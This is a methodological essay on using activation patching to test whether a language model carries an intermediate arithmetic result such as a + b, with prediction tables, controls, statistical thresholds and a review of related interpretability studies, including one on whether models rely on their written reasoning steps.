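*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for intermediate results in LLaMA 3.2-3B by converting its internal states into scores for tokens. For 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts, the intermediate result had the highest score at some point between layers 16 and 27. It ranked first only after an MLP, so the study concludes that the MLP computes it. But the model may not use a number just because it can be read from its internal states, and the MLP may only have amplified a number that was already there.

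For (a + b) · c, a researcher might claim that the last token's state at some layer carries a + b and that later layers multiply it by c. Patching can test such a claim if the researcher works out in advance what each rival explanation predicts.

### The claim and the effect that bears on it

A testable hypothesis specifies the prompts, where the model carries the intermediate result, and how it uses that result. One such hypothesis is that when the model correctly answers "(a + b) · c =" with one-digit numbers, its residual stream at "=" after layer L carries a + b, and later layers multiply this sum by c. This hypothesis does not specify where the model does the addition.

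The main experiment is a denoising patch from a donor into a recipient, which measures the pure indirect effect. The outcome should be the model's output, not a logit difference. Also patching in the other direction completes the four runs needed to calculate the interaction. If the donor changes both the sum and c, the interaction is nonzero when the later layers multiply the two, but zero when the site holds the product a · c and the later layers only add b · c to it.

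### Numbers that separate the rivals

The donor (1 + 6) · 3 and the recipient (2 + 3) · 4 distinguish transfer of the sum from transfer of the answer, but they don't separate all the other hypotheses. Transferring only c gives 5 · 3 = 15, and transferring the product a · c also gives 1 · 3 + 3 · 4 = 15. The researcher should therefore calculate the output under every hypothesis before choosing the prompts.

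The donor (9 + 3) · 5, whose answer is 60, works better with two recipients, one with the same operations and one with both operations changed.

| What the later layers use from the site | Recipient (5 + 4) · 7 | Recipient (5 − 4) + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 8 |
| **The donor's sum (the claim)** | **84** | **19** |
| Copies of a and b | 84 | 13 |
| a alone | 91 | 12 |
| b alone | 56 | 9 |
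| c alone | 45 | 6 |
| The product a · c | 73 | No clear prediction |
| The sum and c | 60 | 17 |
| All three inputs | 60 | 11 |
| The donor's answer | 60 | 60 |

The study needs both recipients. (5 + 4) · 7 tests whether the later layers multiply, while (5 − 4) + 7 distinguishes a finished sum from copies of the numbers being added, and the final answer from the values used to compute it. If the outputs are 60 and 17, the last token already holds c as well as the sum. The claim could still be true, but to test it the researcher would have to patch only the directions that carry the sum.

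Such a patch also helps test a rival explanation that the table leaves out. If the site holds copies of a and b together with the donor's plus sign, the outputs are 84 and 19, exactly as for the sum. The researcher can find the directions in which the state varies with the sum across many addition prompts, and patch only those. The plus sign is the same in all of these prompts, so the directions shouldn't carry it. If the state holds separate, equally strong linear codes for a and b, raising their total from 9 to 12 adds 1.5 to each, and the output is still (6.5 − 5.5) + 7 = 8. A finished sum would give 19. However, an output of 8 wouldn't refute the claim, because the model may store sums and differences in different directions.

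### Thresholds and test data

The researcher needs one set of prompts for designing the experiment and another for testing the claim. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, also chooses the layer by measuring how well a direction predicts the variable, without looking at any intervention results. This prevents a search for the layer with the most favourable outcome, but a value can be readable where the model doesn't use it, as in Merin's experiment with countries and capitals. For a claim about use, it seems better to choose the layer by patching the design prompts, then keep it fixed and test it once on new numbers.

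The thresholds have to be fixed before that test. These would be reasonable, though any exact figures are a matter of judgement:

- *Support:* the model gives both predicted outputs (84 and 19 in the example) for more than half of the test items, and the 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above half.
- *Evidence against:* the interval lies entirely below 5 per cent, although the same procedure transfers the final answer from a late layer at least 90 per cent of the time.
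- *Unresolved:* anything else.

With 400 independent items, an observed rate of 60 per cent has a confidence interval of about 55 to 65 per cent, and zero successes would rule out a true rate above 0.9 per cent. Items that reuse the same prompts are not independent, so the analysis should group them by prompt.

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, one criterion for the preregistered repeat was an average contrast below 0.10 logits. The exploratory runs had already given a median of about 0.007, so the repeat was unlikely to fail this criterion, and passing it was weak evidence. The paper treats its relative criterion as more informative.

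Researchers also often check results as they arrive and stop once the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid even when researchers do this. A version that adapts to the data's variance reduced the resources needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

### The controls

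Each control needs a possible result that would count against the claim. Only the sum should matter, so the study adds two donors, one with the recipient's answer but a different sum, and one with the recipient's sum but a different answer.

| Control | Rival or error it tests for | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Third-answer pair, donor (9 + 3) · 5 into (5 + 4) · 7 | The answer, a single input or the product a · c | 60, 91, 56, 45 or 73 instead of 84 |
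| Same-answer donor, (6 + 1) · 9 | Answer transfer | 63 instead of 7 · 7 = 49 |
| Same-sum donor, (7 + 2) · 5 | Transfer of general context | The answer changes from 63 |
| Absent answer: 84 and 19 appear in neither prompt | Fetching a number from the text | The effect appears only when the text contains the predicted number |
| Changed operations, (5 − 4) + 7 | Copies of the inputs, or the answer | 13, 11 or 60 instead of 19 |
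| Reverse patch, completing the four runs | Later layers that add instead of multiplying | An interaction of 0 instead of 60 − 84 − 45 + 63 = −6 |
| Random directions, and directions fitted to scrambled sums | Any disturbance of similar size | They produce the predicted outputs about as often |
| Joint patch with other tokens | A sum spread over several positions | 84 appears only when the researcher patches several tokens together |
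| Whole-state patches at the next layer and a late layer | A procedure that can't transfer anything | None, but if the late patch doesn't give 60, a null result is uninformative |
| Each state copied back into its own run | Damage from the procedure | None, but a changed answer makes the test invalid |

If the site also holds c, the same-answer and same-sum tests require the patch that transfers only the sum's directions.

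Eftekharizadeh's results show why the scrambled directions and the donors with matched content matter. The experiments tested whether a model explaining its answer draws on a hint that influenced that answer. The hint said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In one test, patching states from the answering run into the explanation run moved the measured output by 0.194. A donor with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which hint the donor contained.

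In another test, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that predicted the hint very well, and patching it had a larger effect than patching a random direction with realistic geometry. But directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. With only the random direction as a control, the effect would have looked specific to the hint. Eftekharizadeh requires the upper confidence limit of the share reproduced by scrambled labels to be below 50 per cent, and also measures how much each patch changes the state, because directions of equal length can change it by very different amounts.

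The whole procedure should first work on a network whose computation the researcher knows. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends testing on transformers compiled with Tracr and repeating the analysis with randomised labels or weights. Correct answers alone do not make a model suitable for this test. Quirke trained three small transformers that learned addition and subtraction perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact state that a patch could transfer.

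### How many runs it takes

If the model's answer is a single token, each run needs one forward pass. Testing one site with the controls above takes 21 passes per item.

| Runs | Passes |
|---|---|
| Unpatched donors and recipients | 5 |
| Main donor into both recipients | 2 |
| Reverse patch, same-answer donor, same-sum donor and self-patch | 4 |
| Sum, random and scrambled directions, into both recipients | 6 |
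| Next layer, into both recipients | 2 |
| Late layer | 1 |
| Joint patch | 1 |

For 400 items, that makes 8,400 passes. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model takes 13 patched runs per layer, since comparing layers needs no extra runs. With the five unpatched runs, this makes 421 passes per item, or 168,400 for all 400 items.

Some models split numbers into digits, so a multi-digit answer takes several forward passes, and two predictions may share a first digit. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues left two such models out of the arithmetic circuit tests in their benchmark.

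Joint patches make a complete search impossible. With an eight-token prompt, a single layer has 28 pairs of positions and 255 possible combinations. Because components interact, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed, the researcher can't infer the effects of untested combinations by adding up the effects of single patches.

### Before claiming that a component does the addition

If the claim passes every test, the last token carries the sum after layer L, but the model may have added the numbers elsewhere. Patching into the recipient (5 − 4) + 7 can help locate the addition. If a patch just before a layer gives 13 and a patch just after it gives 19, the state changed there from separate numbers to a sum. If the two patches give 8 and 19 instead, the layer's attention may have copied in a finished sum, or it may have copied in the two numbers for the MLP to add. A patch between the attention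 and the MLP should give 19 in the first case and 13 in the second.

To support a claim about the MLP, the researcher also has to change its input and let it recompute. In the run on (5 + 4) · 7, the researcher replaces the 5 in the MLP's input with the donor's 9 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the MLP adds, it will write 9 + 4 = 13, and the model will answer 13 · 7 = 91. If it only amplifies an existing sum, it will still write the original sum, 9, and the answer will stay at 63. The researcher has to repeat this for many combinations of a and b, and has to know how the input represents each number so that changing the 5 doesn't also change an existing sum.

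Claims that attention passes on an intermediate result need similar care. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested one attention route in a transformer that solves problems with three inputs, N, B and D. The study replaced what the output positions read from one token of D, but left that token's own residual stream unchanged. The output moved towards the donor's answer only when the donor had a different D, not when it had a different N or B. The route therefore seems to carry D itself rather than a result already calculated from all three inputs.

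### Published standards for evidence

The checklist in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* includes declaring the candidate mechanisms before seeing the outputs, recording the patched states as well as the outputs, and testing predictions on new combinations. It also covers comparisons between methods. In 105 of the study's 185 runs, joint patching seemed to constrain some candidate mechanism less than single-site patching did. But the single-site patches had covered a wider range of values, and after the researchers matched the ranges, only 9 such runs remained.

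Eftekharizadeh proposes pairing every positive result with a control that could falsify it, and describing a failed test only as "not established". Dalton's failed attempt to transfer a carry shows why a failed test needs such cautious wording. The patches did little damage, leaving all the other digits of the answer intact in 92.2 per cent of cases, but the model could still have used a carry the patches didn't reach.

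Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one and explain what would change if they failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. An audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it can't show what the main texts contained.

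For the arithmetic study, such a report would give the frequency of every output in the table, including outputs that no rival explanation predicted. It would also state the main remaining assumptions, which are that the later layers process the patched state as they would a natural one and that they read sums and differences in the same way.

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses part of this design in its counterfactual datasets. It fixes the donor for every recipient in advance, because changing the donor changes what the test measures. In one pair, the recipient is 17 + 25 and the donor is 30 + 47. Only 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, so transferring the donor's "no carry" should change the answer from 42 to 32, which is neither prompt's answer. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions similarly change both the order of the options and their letters,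 which separates a pointer to the right option from the answer letter.

The results for the carry were weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best method gave the predicted output in 65 per cent of cases at its best layer, compared with 45 per cent for patching the whole state. These percentages are also hard to interpret because the predicted answer is the same as the original for half of the randomly chosen pairs, so a patch that does nothing counts as a success on those pairs. This never happens in the (a + b) · c design.

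MIB keeps only examples that the model answers correctly, whereas He and Wu also counted those it got wrong. Excluding errors makes sense when the claim is about how the model gets the right answer, but the report should state how many examples this removed.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that reused these datasets. A nonlinear method raised the average score for the pointer in Llama from 77 to 81 per cent, but the only new result for the carry was no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method can learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Fixed prompt pairs can't rule this out, so the study would still need scrambled labels and a recipient with changed operations.

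### Testing written reasoning steps

The same design can work outside arithmetic. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested whether language models use the reasoning steps they write. Their problems were chains of two to six lookups among made-up words, and the model wrote the result of each lookup before its answer. For every step, they created a donor prompt in which one changed fact led to a different word. They copied the residual stream at that word into the original run and checked whether the model reached the answer the new word implied.

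At layer 8 of Qwen3-4B, the patch succeeded in 76.9 per cent of 851 cases. Patching the same states into random positions succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded 83 per cent of the time, which gives a realistic upper limit. Patches made after the model had written its answer had no effect, as expected.

These controls show that the content of the written steps matters, but the design doesn't fully separate a step from the answer, because the predicted output was also the donor's own answer. The word at the last step of each chain is the answer, so a successful patch there necessarily transfers the answer. For earlier steps, answer transfer seems less likely because the effect was strongest in early layers and disappeared by layer 20 of 36.

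A third-answer pair would show whether patching those earlier steps transfers the intermediate word or the donor's final answer. Suppose the patched word is "Brelk", and the next lookup leads from "Brelk" to "Tavo" in the donor prompt but to "Munsi" in the original. If the model uses the patched word, it should continue with "Munsi" and reach a different final answer from the donor's.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the written word directly, which changed the answer as predicted in 88.2 per cent of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their stated reasoning. Another explanation is that the patch is a weaker intervention. Editing changes the word for every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it.

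### Three objections

This design requires a hypothesis, so it depends on earlier exploration, for which small prompt changes and broad sweeps work well. But because the outcome is the model's actual output, the test can also suggest a better hypothesis than the one researchers started with. If the model repeatedly answers 73 instead of 84, for example, it is probably working with a · c. The researcher would then have to test that idea on new prompts. A rival hypothesis that nobody has listed could still predict the same outputs as the sum.

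The objection that the design suits only tasks with discrete steps is harder to answer. A sum can combine with a new multiplier to give a recognisable third number, but a polite tone or a tendency to refuse has no obvious equivalent. Researchers can measure a continuous change instead. Eftekharizadeh's scale runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the effect of actually changing the hint, and the matched controls still work on it. But a score of 0.4 could come from a partly transferred variable, a partly transferred answer or a general disturbance. For diffuse behaviour, the method supports weaker conclusions, mainly that an effect is specific to some content.

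The compute required also grows with the number of sites. Researchers can reduce it by screening all layers with the main patch and running the full set of controls only where that patch works. *Attribution patching* reduces the compute for screening further by estimating the effects of all components from a fixed number of passes. Mueller and colleagues note that these estimates can be poor. The method also can't show whether the model would output 84, because it estimates a change in a score without running the patches. Screening sites one at a time will miss a sum represented jointly across several tokens. A study with this much compute can support a claim about the site it tested, but it can't establish that no other site carries the sum.
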